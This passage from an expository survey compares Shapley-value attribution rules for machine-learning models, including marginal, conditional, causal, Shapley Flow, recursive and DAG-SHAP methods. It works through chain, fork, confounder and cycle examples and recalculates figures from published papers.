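Heskes and colleagues compare all the rules on the four structures from the discussion of hidden common causes. They call these structures the chain (X1 causes X2), the fork (X2 causes X1), the confounder (a hidden factor causes both) and the cycle (each influences the other). In their example of a fork, X2 is the season, which affects both the temperature X1 and hotel bookings.

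Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* gives the results in general form. The credits for X1 and X2 below use the numbers from the chain example and f = 2·X2.

| Rule | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Conditional | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Conditional, causes first | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Causal | 1, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 |
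| Causal, causes first | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 |

Changing X1 affects the prediction only in the chain and the cycle, and only the two causal rows match this pattern. The marginal rule misses the influence of X1 in the chain and the cycle, and the conditional rule credits X1 in all four cases.

The causal rule passes this test, as expected, because its value function measures exactly what the test checks. The comparison is more useful for showing where the other rules go wrong.

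The causal rule gives the same credits for the chain and the cycle only because this model ignores X1. With f = X1 + 2·X2, all four structures give different answers:

| Structure | X1: direct, indirect | X2: direct, indirect | Causal credit (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 5 |
| Fork | 1.4, 0 | 6, 0.6 | 1.4, 6.6 |
| Confounder | 2, 0 | 6, 0 | 2, 6 |
| Cycle | 1.4, 1 | 5, 0.6 | 2.4, 5.6 |

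The confounder row equals the marginal values and the cycle row equals the conditional ones. Heskes and colleagues prove that, in general, causal values equal marginal values when hidden common causes explain all the dependence between features, and conditional values when mutual influence explains all of it. Anyone who uses one of the older rules to describe effects in the world therefore makes a strong assumption, usually unstated, about where the correlations come from.

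The causal rule can still produce impossible inputs, as the marginal rule does. When an effect is present and its cause is absent, the rule draws the cause without using the effect's value. In the census data, a person's sex helps determine their role in the household. Setting that role to "husband" and drawing sex at random produces female husbands, and a flexible model's output for them could be almost anything. Adding causes before their effects avoids this if there are no hidden common causes.

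### The model's inputs or the world's features

The best-known objection to causal Shapley values is that they apply interventions to the wrong thing. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature in the world, such as the temperature outside, from the number that somebody enters into the model. In their graph, each real feature determines its own input, and the inputs determine the output. No arrow runs from one input to another. If we set the temperature input to 13, the season input stays as it was, and the absent inputs keep their usual joint distribution. So

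E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is the marginal value function. In terms of the four structures, the real features act as hidden common causes of the inputs, so the result agrees with the confounder case.

This argument is strongest when somebody wants to audit or debug a model. The model is a program, and we can type in a different temperature without waiting for the season to change. We only need to know that the inputs cause the output. We don't need a causal graph of the world, so mistakes in one can't distort the results. An input that the program doesn't use always gets 0. On this view, researchers who try to improve Shapley values by estimating conditional expectations more accurately are making them worse. Janzing and colleagues add that the developers of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's software, have switched its routine for tree-based models to the marginal rule.

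Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation but choose not to separate the inputs from the real features, because they want an explanation to reflect how the features affect each other in the world. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so a genetic marker that affects a prediction entirely through a patient's symptoms would get no credit, although most people would call it a cause.

Heskes and colleagues also appeal to norm theory, Kahneman and Miller's psychological account of how people explain events. It holds that people compare what happened with what would have been normal in that context. A temperature of 13 degrees is mild for winter but cool for early autumn. The marginal rule compares both days with the same yearly average, so it gives the same explanation for each. This is a good reason to think people would prefer causal values, but Heskes and colleagues didn't test their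 explanations on users, and they say such studies are still necessary.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They compare only the marginal and conditional rules, and present one experiment in favour of each.

The first experiment used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

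This test favours the marginal rule almost by construction. In a linear model, the marginal value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. The model's output changes by exactly this amount when somebody resets only that feature to its average. Real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others. If a new job raises someone's income, it may also affect their savings and debts, and all of these changes will affect the output of the bank's model.

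For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response by adding up the measurements of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by marginal values.

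Conditional values help here because they give some credit to genes that the lasso may have dropped by chance, but they still don't show whether a gene is a cause or only correlates with one. Elastic net regression instead spreads its weights across correlated genes, and Chen and colleagues found that marginal values for such a model also reflect the correlations better.

"True to the data" here means reflecting correlations, so the two options leave out the causal rule. In another example from the paper, a linear model predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional rule also gives credit to body mass index, which the model doesn't use. The causal rule would give body mass index credit only if the graph contained a path from it to a feature the model uses, such as blood pressure.

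The causal rule combines the model's function with causal relations to describe how the prediction would change, on average, if something changed a feature in the world. This is the right rule for an applicant who is thinking about a new job, while the marginal rule is right for an engineer who wants to know what the program does with each number. Most of the dispute seems to come from treating these two questions as the same. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as an ongoing debate.

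A more recent criticism applies to both sides. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores but rejects all women without checking theirs. The bank rejects Alice, who has a bad credit score, but her score plays no part in the decision.

Causal Shapley values can't capture that. Suppose sex and credit score are independent, half of all applicants are men and half have good scores. A quarter of applicants then get a loan. Knowing either that Alice is a woman or that her score is bad lowers her chance of a loan from 1/4 to 0, so each feature gets a value of −1/8. Urbaniak and colleagues handle such cases by holding some intermediate events fixed at what actually happened. Here, they hold fixed that Alice never failed a credit check.

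The criticism is correct, but it applies to every method that uses only inputs and outputs, including the causal rule. A bank that checked scores first and then rejected all women would make the same decisions, so these methods would give the same explanation for both banks. Explaining which step led to Alice's rejection requires a model of the steps.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues illustrate their argument with data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on a random 80% of the days. The features were the number of days since January 2011, two variables for the time of year (a sine and a cosine), and four for the weather (temperature, how warm it felt, wind speed and humidity). They assumed a causal order of day number, then season, then weather. They attributed any remaining dependence between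 the two season variables to a hidden common cause, and any among the weather variables to mutual influence.

Over the whole test set, the marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to season.

The difference is clearest on two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature.

| | October 10 | December 3 |
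|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 13 | 13.27 |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| For the time of year, both are | relatively low | relatively high |

In the chain example, if the temperature, X2, is 3 on two days and the season, X1, is 2 on one day and −2 on the other, the model predicts 6 on both days.

| Rule | Credit (X1, X2) when X1 = 2 | Credit (X1, X2) when X1 = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
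| Causal | 1, 5 | −1, 7 |
| Causal, causes first | 2, 4 | −2, 8 |

The results for the real model had the same pattern. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. The cause-first values of Frye and colleagues heavily emphasized the season. Causal values over all orders credited both season and temperature, and gave different explanations for the two days. Heskes and colleagues consider this last approach the most natural of the three.

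The experiment shows that the choice of rule matters in practice, but it can't show which rule is right, because nobody knows the correct division of credit. Its treatment of the calendar is also weak. Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, rebuilt the experiment in newer software, and the code computes both season variables directly from the day number, so setting the day number should fix the season exactly. If the simulation did this, the cause-first rule would give the season's credit to the day number and none to the season variables.

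This didn't happen, because Heskes and colleagues modelled the features with a joint Gaussian distribution, which captures only linear relations and so misses most of the link between a day number and a repeating yearly cycle. They also assumed a hidden common cause, so when only one of the two season variables is present, the simulation draws the other independently and can produce combinations that match no date in the year. Treating the date as a single player would avoid both problems. Olsen extends the method to non-Gaussian distributions, and says this is very important because many real datasets are far from Gaussian.

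### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

So far, the causal values have explained a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use the same formula to explain an outcome Y in the world. Their do-Shapley value is the Shapley value of the game

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Jung and colleagues give the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, bug reports and other factors contribute to keeping customers. The company can enter any combination of inputs into a predictive model and see the output, but it can't do that with its customers. Jung and colleagues call such an outcome "inaccessible". The company must then infer the effects of interventions from existing data and the causal graph. They prove that this is possible if no chain of hidden common causes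 connects a variable to one of its direct effects.

If Y is the output of a model, the do-Shapley value is the causal Shapley value. Some later papers, such as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), use the two names interchangeably. The distinction is still useful because an outcome and a model's prediction of it can have very different causes.

Jung and colleagues justify their value with four axioms, stated for an outcome whose average is 0:

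- Perfect assignment: the contributions add up to E[ Y | do(x) ], the expected outcome when an intervention sets every feature.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features we set.
- Causal symmetry: two features get the same credit if setting one always has the same effect on the distribution of Y as setting the other.
- Causal approximation: for any group of features S, the sum of their contributions should be close to E[ Y | do(x_S) ]. More exactly, the contributions must minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors over all groups, for some choice of positive weights.

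They prove that the do-Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies all four axioms. They stress that, unlike Shapley's theorem, this result doesn't start from a given value function. But the fourth axiom requires the contributions to approximate E[ Y | do(x_S) ], which is the value function. Someone who prefers the conditional rule could replace that expression with E[ Y | x_S ], so the theorem is unlikely to settle which rule to use.

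The credits also don't fully explain an individual outcome. Suppose that bike rentals in the chain example equal 2·X2 plus independent noise with mean 0, and that rentals one day were 7 above average. The do-Shapley values are 1 for X1 and 5 for X2, as before, which leaves 1 unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that, if the noise is additive and Y shares no hidden causes with the features, adding the noise as another player gives it exactly this remainder and leaves the other credits unchanged.

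The gap between explaining an outcome and explaining a prediction is widest when the outcome causes some of the features. In Martin and Haufe's example of breakfast and diabetes, blood glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

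Suppose a patient has a carbohydrate intake of 100 and a glucose level of 140. The large breakfast explains the high glucose level well, so an ideal model gives only about a 2% probability of diabetes, 13 percentage points below the average.

| Value | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley, for the prediction | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| do-Shapley, for the disease | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley, for the disease | 0 | 0.17 |

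The causal values describe the model correctly. If we set glucose to 140 and don't know what the patient ate, the average prediction is about 73%, and learning about the large breakfast lowers it sharply. The do-Shapley values are both 0, also correctly, because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicates the disease.

Martin and Haufe designed the cc-Shapley value in the last row for that purpose. It sets the other features by intervention but only observes the feature whose importance we want to measure, so each contribution is

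E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Glucose gets credit as a sign of diabetes, and breakfast gets none. However, the values lose efficiency, because a feature switches from observed to set when it joins S and the contributions along an order no longer telescope. For this patient they add up to 0.17 rather than −0.13, the difference between the patient's probability of diabetes and the average.

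## Credit given to the edges of the graph

In the chain example, X1 raises the prediction by 2, entirely through its effect on X2. Efficiency requires the feature credits to add up to 6, so this 2 can count only once. Marginal values give it to X2, for a split of 0 and 6, so the credits don't show the influence of X1. Cause-first values give it to X1, for a split of 2 and 4, so the credit of X2 no longer shows how much the prediction depends on X2. Causal values over all orders give half to each, for a split of 1 and 5.

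Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, tried a chain of four features. Each feature after the first was an exact copy of the one before, and the model used only the last. Marginal values give all the credit to the last feature, and cause-first values give it all to the first. Conditional and causal values give each feature a quarter, and each share would be smaller in a longer chain.

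Wang and colleagues give credit to the edges instead. The 2 then appears on the edge from X1 to X2 and again on the edge from X2 to the model, as the same water flows through two successive lengths of pipe. These two credits should not be added together. The credits that must sum to the total change in the model's output are those on all the edges crossing any single cut between the graph's sources and that output.

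### Shapley Flow: messages along the edges

Shapley Flow explains the difference between the prediction for an observed input and the prediction for a background input, such as a typical patient. Averaging over many background inputs gives the same total as before, which is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Shapley Flow adds a node to the graph for the model's output, with an edge from each feature the model uses. It also adds a node for each variable's noise term, with an edge to that variable.

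At the start, every node has its background value. Each edge can send the current value of the node at its tail to the node at its head, which goes on using the background value until a message arrives. The algorithm is a depth-first search, meaning that it follows each path to its end before starting on another:

1. Set one source (a node without incoming edges) to its observed value.
2. Send the new value along one of the source's outgoing edges. The node that receives it recalculates its own value and at once sends the result along its own outgoing edges, one after another.
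3. Whenever a message reaches the output, credit the change in the output to every edge on the path that the message took.
4. When a node has used all its outgoing edges, go back to the previous node and continue with its remaining edges. Then move on to the next source.
5. Repeat for every order in which the sources and the outgoing edges of each node could take their turns, and average the credits.

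In the chain example, the sources are X1 and the noise term U, both observed at 2. We can use a background of 0 for both, since the equations are linear and 0 is their average. If X1 goes first, X2 rises from 0 to 1 and the output from 0 to 2, so X1 → X2 and X2 → f each get 2. Then U goes, X2 rises to 3 and the output to 6, so U → X2 and X2 → f each get 4. The other order gives the same credits:

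| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | 2 |
| U → X2 | 4 |
| X2 → f | 6 |

The credit flowing into X2 equals the credit flowing out of it. Wang and colleagues show that this conservation of flow holds at every node between the sources and the output.

### Where the model begins

Efficiency now applies to boundaries. A boundary splits the nodes into two groups, the first containing all the sources and the second containing the output, with every edge between them running from the first group to the second. The second group counts as the model, and the edges that cross the boundary are its inputs. The credits of these edges must add up to the whole change in the prediction.

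The model f = X1 + 2·X2, where the total is 8, has two useful boundaries.

| Edge | Credit | Crosses the boundary next to f | Crosses the boundary next to the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 2 | yes | yes |
| X1 → X2 | 2 | no | yes |
| U → X2 | 4 | no | yes |
| X2 → f | 6 | yes | no |

The boundary next to f gives 2 to X1 and 6 to X2, which are the marginal values. The boundary next to the sources gives 4 to X1 and 4 to the noise term of X2, which matches the cause-first values. The causal values of 3 and 5 are halfway between the marginal and cause-first values.

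Wang and colleagues use this to reinterpret the dispute over whether to intervene on a model's inputs or on features in the world. Both sides explain a model, but they disagree about where the model begins. An engineer checking the program can look at the edges into f. Someone who wants to know what would happen if X1 changed can add up the credit on X1's outgoing edges, which gives 4. This seems a better resolution than using one number for both purposes.

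When the model isn't linear, the effect of one edge can depend on which other edges have already transmitted their changes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns 1 if either of two features is 1. Both features change from 0 to 1. Blocking either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that tested one edge at a time would give both edges 0 credit. Averaging each edge's effect over the two possible orders gives each edge 1/2.

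Wang and colleagues suggest that their method helps users reason about what happens if a causal link breaks. In a linear model, an edge's credit equals the change in output that breaking the edge would cause, but it need not in other models. In the example above, each edge has a credit of 1/2, but breaking one changes nothing and breaking both changes the output by 1.

### Boundary consistency

The edge X1 → f crosses both boundaries in the example above, and it would be odd if its credit depended on which one we considered. Wang and colleagues' boundary consistency axiom requires an edge to get the same credit on every boundary it crosses. Without this axiom, adding detail about the inside of a model could change the credit of edges upstream, even if the model still computed the same function.

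The axiom explains why the search has to be depth-first. Suppose X1 sends its new value to X2, then U sends its value, and only afterwards X1 sends its value to f. Both boundaries in the example above allow this sequence. But Wang and colleagues also add a single starting node with an edge to each source, which creates another boundary just after that node. At this boundary, everything from the sources onwards is treated as a single function that responds in full to the change in one source before the next source changes, so U can't send its value partway through the response to X1. They construct a game in which allowing such interruptions gives the same edge positive credit on one boundary and zero on another. Depth-first search produces exactly the sequences that are consistent with every boundary.

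Shapley Flow is provably the only rule that satisfies boundary consistency along with versions of efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. There is no separate symmetry axiom, but the efficiency axiom includes an equivalent assumption. When a game's value depends on the order of the messages, this axiom defines the total as the equally weighted average over all permitted sequences. As with the precedence value, the theorem therefore assumes equal weighting.

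If the graph's only edges are one from each feature to the model, Shapley Flow gives the ordinary marginal values. If the graph is a tree, the edges from its leaves get the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. On other graphs, the edges into a nonlinear model can differ from the marginal values, because depth-first search leaves out some orders of the model's inputs.

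### Linear models and a survival prediction

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on linear models, where the right answers are known. A feature's direct effect is its coefficient times its change from its background value. What they call the indirect effect is the whole change in the output when an intervention moves the feature from its background value to its observed one. The tests used random graphs with ten nodes and a health survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements each. The table gives the absolute errors averaged over 1,000 test cases and all the nodes.

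| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, random graphs | Intervention, survey | Intervention, random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A method that gives each feature one number can't match two different targets, so the table is more useful for showing how far apart the targets are. It also shows that conditional values match neither target. Wang and colleagues didn't include the causal values of Heskes and colleagues, which would also have failed because they give a feature only part of its indirect effect.

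In another example that used the survey data, the model was a set of boosted decision trees that predicted survival, with higher outputs for a higher risk of death. The causal graph started from age, race and sex, which influenced a poverty index and various blood and body measurements. Wang and colleagues drew the graph by hand and call it an oversimplification. They estimated each variable from its parents and treated what was left over as noise.

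One example compares a person aged 40 with a background person aged 35. Among other differences, the older person has less magnesium in their blood, 1.19 rather than 1.37.

| Method | Credit for age |
|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.16 |
| Conditional | −0.26 |

The conditional value makes age look protective, although older people in the data die sooner. This happens because magnesium comes before age in half of the orders. People with as little magnesium as this person tend to be older than 40, so learning that this person is only 40 lowers the predicted risk. Magnesium gets a conditional credit of 0.20, ten times its marginal credit, partly because it is a proxy for age.

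The conditional value correctly describes what somebody who already has the blood test learns from the age. It is a bad answer to the question most readers would have in mind, which is whether being 40 rather than 35 raises the risk. The same problem occurred with 100 background people, whose average age was 50. A person aged 51 had a conditional credit for age of 0.23, while the marginal and asymmetric values were −0.07 and −0.08. This time the person's blood pressure suggested somebody younger.

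Shapley Flow showed that age also acted through blood pressure, which explains why age's asymmetric value was larger than its marginal one. It also explained why serum protein had a marginal credit of −0.09 but an asymmetric credit of 0. Wang and colleagues had added a node called "blood protein" to represent what several measurements had in common, and this node received the credit. A reader who saw only the asymmetric values might conclude that serum protein didn't matter, but the zero resulted from how the graph grouped the measurements.

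Crediting edges also helps when a feature's direct and indirect effects are in opposite directions, because the two would partly cancel out in a single credit for the feature. Wang and colleagues found this for the effects of age and sex on predicted income across 1,000 people in the census data. Crediting edges makes the explanation longer, however, and even for these fairly small graphs the published diagrams show only the ten largest edges.

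### Recursive Shapley values: credit from the top down

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) proposed the recursive Shapley value, another way to divide credit among edges. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) extended it to graphs with noise. Both papers are about how a change in the sources spreads to an outcome, which can be a model's prediction or a real-world quantity.

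The rule starts at the sources and works down:

- The first game divides the total among the sources. A coalition of sources takes its new values while the others keep their background values, and the changes spread through the whole graph.
- The next games divide each source's credit among its outgoing edges. The value of a coalition of edges is the credit that the source would have received in the first game if only those edges had passed on its new value.
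- Every later node adds up the credit on its incoming edges and divides it among its outgoing edges in the same way.

Suppose X2 is a copy of X1, the outcome is X1·X2, and X1 changes from 0 to 1. The outcome also changes from 0 to 1, and X1 gets the full credit of 1. If only one of X1's two edges passes on the change, the outcome stays at 0, so each edge gets 1/2. The standard direct and indirect effects in the theory of causation each let the change through only one route, so both are 0 and explain none of the change in the outcome.

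Four axioms determine the rule. Credit must be conserved at every node. Two outgoing edges of a node must get the same credit if they are interchangeable in that node's game, and an edge that never matters in that game must get nothing. When two such games are added, each edge's credits must be added too. The last three axioms refer to games that the recursion has already defined, so the theorem fixes the split within each game but doesn't show that these are the right games to use.

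Shapley Flow and the recursive rule each have a uniqueness theorem, and they agree on linear models, but their answers can differ on other models. Suppose two sources each raise a variable M by 1, taking it from 0 to 2. The variables P and Q are copies of M, and the output is P²·Q, which rises from 0 to 8. The recursive rule gives 4 to each of M's outgoing edges, because neither has any effect without the other. In Shapley Flow, the change arrives in two steps. The first raises the output by 1, which the edges split equally. The second raises it by 7, of which the edge to P gets 4.5 and the edge to Q gets 2.5, for totals of 5 and 3. If a single source had raised M by 2, Shapley Flow would also have given 4 to each edge. The recursive answer seems slightly more natural as a measure of how M passes on its change, since it doesn't depend on the number of steps in which the change arrived.

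Singal and Michailidis illustrate their method with a simulated model of income. Changing both race and sex from 0 to 1 for a person aged 40 raises the probability of a high income from 0.46 to 0.89. They divide this increase of 0.43 among the edges into income and compare these shares with path-specific effects, which measure each path with all the others switched off.

| Edge into income | Recursive Shapley value | Path-specific effects |
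|---|---|---|
| From race | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| From sex | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| From education | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| From working hours | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The path-specific effects add up to too much because the probability rises along an S-shaped curve. Each effect is calculated from a starting probability of 0.46, where the curve is almost at its steepest, without including the increase caused by the other paths. If the simulation has no direct effects of race and sex, the total falls to 0.05, with 0.04 passing through education and 0.01 through working hours. The recursive rule recovers these values.

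The result in a second example is harder to accept. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A simple graph has an edge from each throw to the bottle, and each thrower gets 1/2 of the credit. A more detailed graph includes the two hits, with an edge from Suzy's hit to Billy's because his rock can't hit the bottle once hers has broken it. Each thrower still gets 1/2. Singal and Michailidis count this as an advantage, since the relation between the throws and the outcome is the same in both graphs.

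But most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. Giving credit to edges doesn't solve the problem, because the recursive rule gives 3/4 to the edge from Suzy's hit to the bottle and 1/4 to the edge from Billy's hit, although Billy's rock never hits. As with Alice's loan, an explanation of what actually happened has to hold some of the actual events fixed, and averaging over what could have happened doesn't do that.

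### DAG-SHAP: fixing what each edge transmits

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (June 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues instead use edges to find a single credit for each feature. They want these credits to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to edges first and then adds up the credit on each feature's outgoing edges.

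An edge intervention fixes the value that one feature sends to one child. Suppose age influences both education and the predicted income. We can calculate education as if the person were 50 while the model receives an age drawn at random. An ordinary intervention on age would change both. For a set S of edges,

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the edges in S transmit their observed values ],

where the other edges transmit whatever values their parents happen to take. An order of the edges is admissible if every edge into a feature comes before every edge out of it. The credit of an edge is then the precedence Shapley value of Faigle and Kern, with edges as the players.

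The graph with two features has three edges. X1 → X2 must come before X2 → f, and X1 → f can come anywhere, so the edges have the same three admissible orders as players a, b and c in the earlier game.

For f = X1 + 2·X2 in the chain example, DAG-SHAP gives 2 to X1 → X2, 2 to X1 → f and 4 to X2 → f. Shapley Flow gave 6 to X2 → f. DAG-SHAP always adds this edge after X1 → X2, when the expected value of X2 is already 1, so the edge gets credit only for the remaining 2 units of X2. The credits for the three edges add up to 8, and each feature gets 4, as with cause-first values.

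Sun and colleagues judge methods by four properties:

- Causality: credit depends on the effects of interventions and not on correlations.
- Efficiency: the usual axiom, applied to the credits of the features.
- Externality: a feature can share in the gains from combining with its descendants.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, without what it inherits from its causes.

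They argue that each of seven earlier methods lacks at least one of these properties. Cause-first values, for example, lack externality because a cause never enters after its effects. They call DAG-SHAP the only method with all four, but their proofs establish that it has them and don't rule out another method that does.

XOR shows roughly how much externality DAG-SHAP provides. Suppose the graph has an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2 and the output is 1, so there is 1/2 to divide. Whichever of X1 → f and X2 → f comes later gets the whole amount. This is X2 → f in two of the three orders, so X1 gets 1/6 and X2 gets 1/3. Cause-first values were 0 and 1/2, and without the arrow both features would get 1/4. DAG-SHAP therefore shrinks the jump that Heskes and colleagues objected to but doesn't remove it. The credits also depend on the length of the path, and become 1/8 and 3/8 if there is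 a variable between X1 and X2 that the model doesn't use.

If X1 affects the output only through X2, the externality disappears. Only one order is then admissible, and the credits equal the cause-first values. For example, if X2 is the XOR of X1 and a noise term, and the model returns X2, then X1 gets no credit, even though flipping it would flip the output.

### A published example, recalculated

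Sun and colleagues compare edge interventions with ordinary ones in a small example. X1 and U are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, X2 = X1 + U, and the output is Y = max(X1, X2). They observe X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, so Y = 2. They report DAG-SHAP credits of 3/2 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, whereas the causal Shapley values are 3/4 and 5/4. They conclude that only DAG-SHAP identifies X1 as more important.

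These figures depend on a mistake. The calculation sets the value of the empty coalition to 0 but averages over the features' distributions in later steps. The average of Y is 1, because X2 is never smaller than X1 and the average of X1 + U is 1. That leaves 1 to divide and not 2. The published table also has 5/4 for the expected output when only X1 → Y is fixed, which should be 7/6. The correct contributions are:

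| Order of the edges | X1 → X2 | X1 → Y | X2 → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → Y, X2 → Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → Y, X1 → Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → Y, X1 → X2, X2 → Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Average | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

DAG-SHAP gives X1 4/9 + 1/18 = 1/2, the same as X2. The causal values become 1/4 for X1 and 3/4 for X2. DAG-SHAP still gives X1 more credit than the causal rule does, but it no longer ranks X1 first. The cause-first values are also 1/2 and 1/2.

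Sun and colleagues use a second example against cause-first values, in which X2 = X1·U, Y = X1·X2, and both features are observed at 1. They start from X1 = 0 and report 2/3 for X1 and 1/3 for X2. But their own definition starts from the average prediction, 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to divide between the features.

| Rule | Credit (X1, X2) for the maximum | Credit (X1, X2) for the product |
|---|---|---|
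| Causal, all orders | 1/4, 3/4 | 5/12, 5/12 |
| Causal, causes first | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1/2, 1/2 | 5/12, 5/12 |
| Shapley Flow, with U credited to X2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/3 |

Sun and colleagues consider it evident that X1 matters more than X2 in the product. With the average prediction as the baseline, only Shapley Flow gives X1 more credit than X2. U enters before X1 in half of its orders, so X1 can receive credit for combining with the noise in X2.

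### Tests of DAG-SHAP

Nobody knows the correct credits, so Sun and colleagues construct a benchmark. They split each cause into copies, one for each outgoing edge, calculate cause-first causal values on the new graph, and add up the copies' values.

For the synthetic data, X1 and X2 were uniform between 0 and 10. X3 and X4 were each the sum of X1, X2 and a noise term with the same distribution, and the outcome was X1·X3 + X2·X4, which averages about 167. The other tests used six features from the census data and a wage dataset with IQ, education and years in the current job. The table shows the average absolute distance from the benchmark when the model was a neural network.

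| Method | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, all orders | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came first for boosted decision trees, although its lead in the census data was smaller (0.40 against 0.52 for causal values).

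The benchmark is close to DAG-SHAP by construction, because once every copied cause has only one outgoing edge, an admissible order of the features is equivalent to an admissible order of the edges. The experiment therefore confirms that the software calculates roughly what it should and that the choice of method greatly affects the credits, but it can't show that DAG-SHAP's credits are right. A supporter of causal values over all orders would reject the benchmark for the same reason they would reject DAG-SHAP.

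### Does Shapley Flow ignore a feature's own influence?

Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values out of these experiments because all the features in their datasets have some influence of their own. They argue that both methods allow only the sources to have such influence, and that features in the middle merely pass on what they receive.

For Shapley Flow, this is only true if the graph has no noise nodes. In the chain example, X2 would then be 1 instead of the observed 3, and 4 of the 6 units of credit could not be assigned to any edge. But Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that every variable has an independent noise node, and they added such nodes in the survival example. The edge U → X2 explicitly shows X2's own influence. The exclusion probably left out the most interesting comparison.

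The objection is stronger against the recursive rule, which averages over the noise. In the chain example, changing X1 from 0 to 2 raises the expected output by 2, and each of the two edges along the path gets a credit of 2. The other 4 isn't credited to any edge because it doesn't result from a change in X1. Singal and Michailidis set out to explain the effect of changing the sources, so this is a limit of their method's intended scope. Making U a source as well would give credits of 2, 4 and 6, as in Shapley Flow.

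The complaint about efficiency is correct but matters less. In the model f = X1 + 2·X2, summing the credit on each feature's outgoing edges gives 4 for X1 and 6 for X2. Together they make 10, which exceeds the total of 8 because Shapley Flow counts 2 twice by design. Anyone who needs credits that sum to the total can use the edges that cross a single boundary.

One practical advantage of DAG-SHAP is that it needs only the distribution of each feature given its parents, whereas Shapley Flow needs the value of the noise term for the person in question. Sun and colleagues, discussing a different noise-based method, point out that the graph and observational data generally don't determine such values. Wang and colleagues got around this for numerical features by assuming that the noise is the difference between a feature's actual and predicted values. This works if the noise is additive, as in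 the chain example, but for other features it is a further assumption about how the data arise.

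## Credit given to each variable's own noise

Noise-based methods treat the noise terms in a causal graph as the players, so each variable gets credit only for the part of its value that its parents don't determine. For example, if a train leaves fifteen minutes late and spent ten of those minutes waiting for a delayed connection, its departure delay gets credit for only the other five.

Shapley Flow also includes noise terms as extra nodes, but here they are the only players. This makes two of the earlier choices unnecessary. The noise terms are independent of each other, so the marginal, conditional and causal value functions are all the same. No noise term causes another, so every order is admissible.

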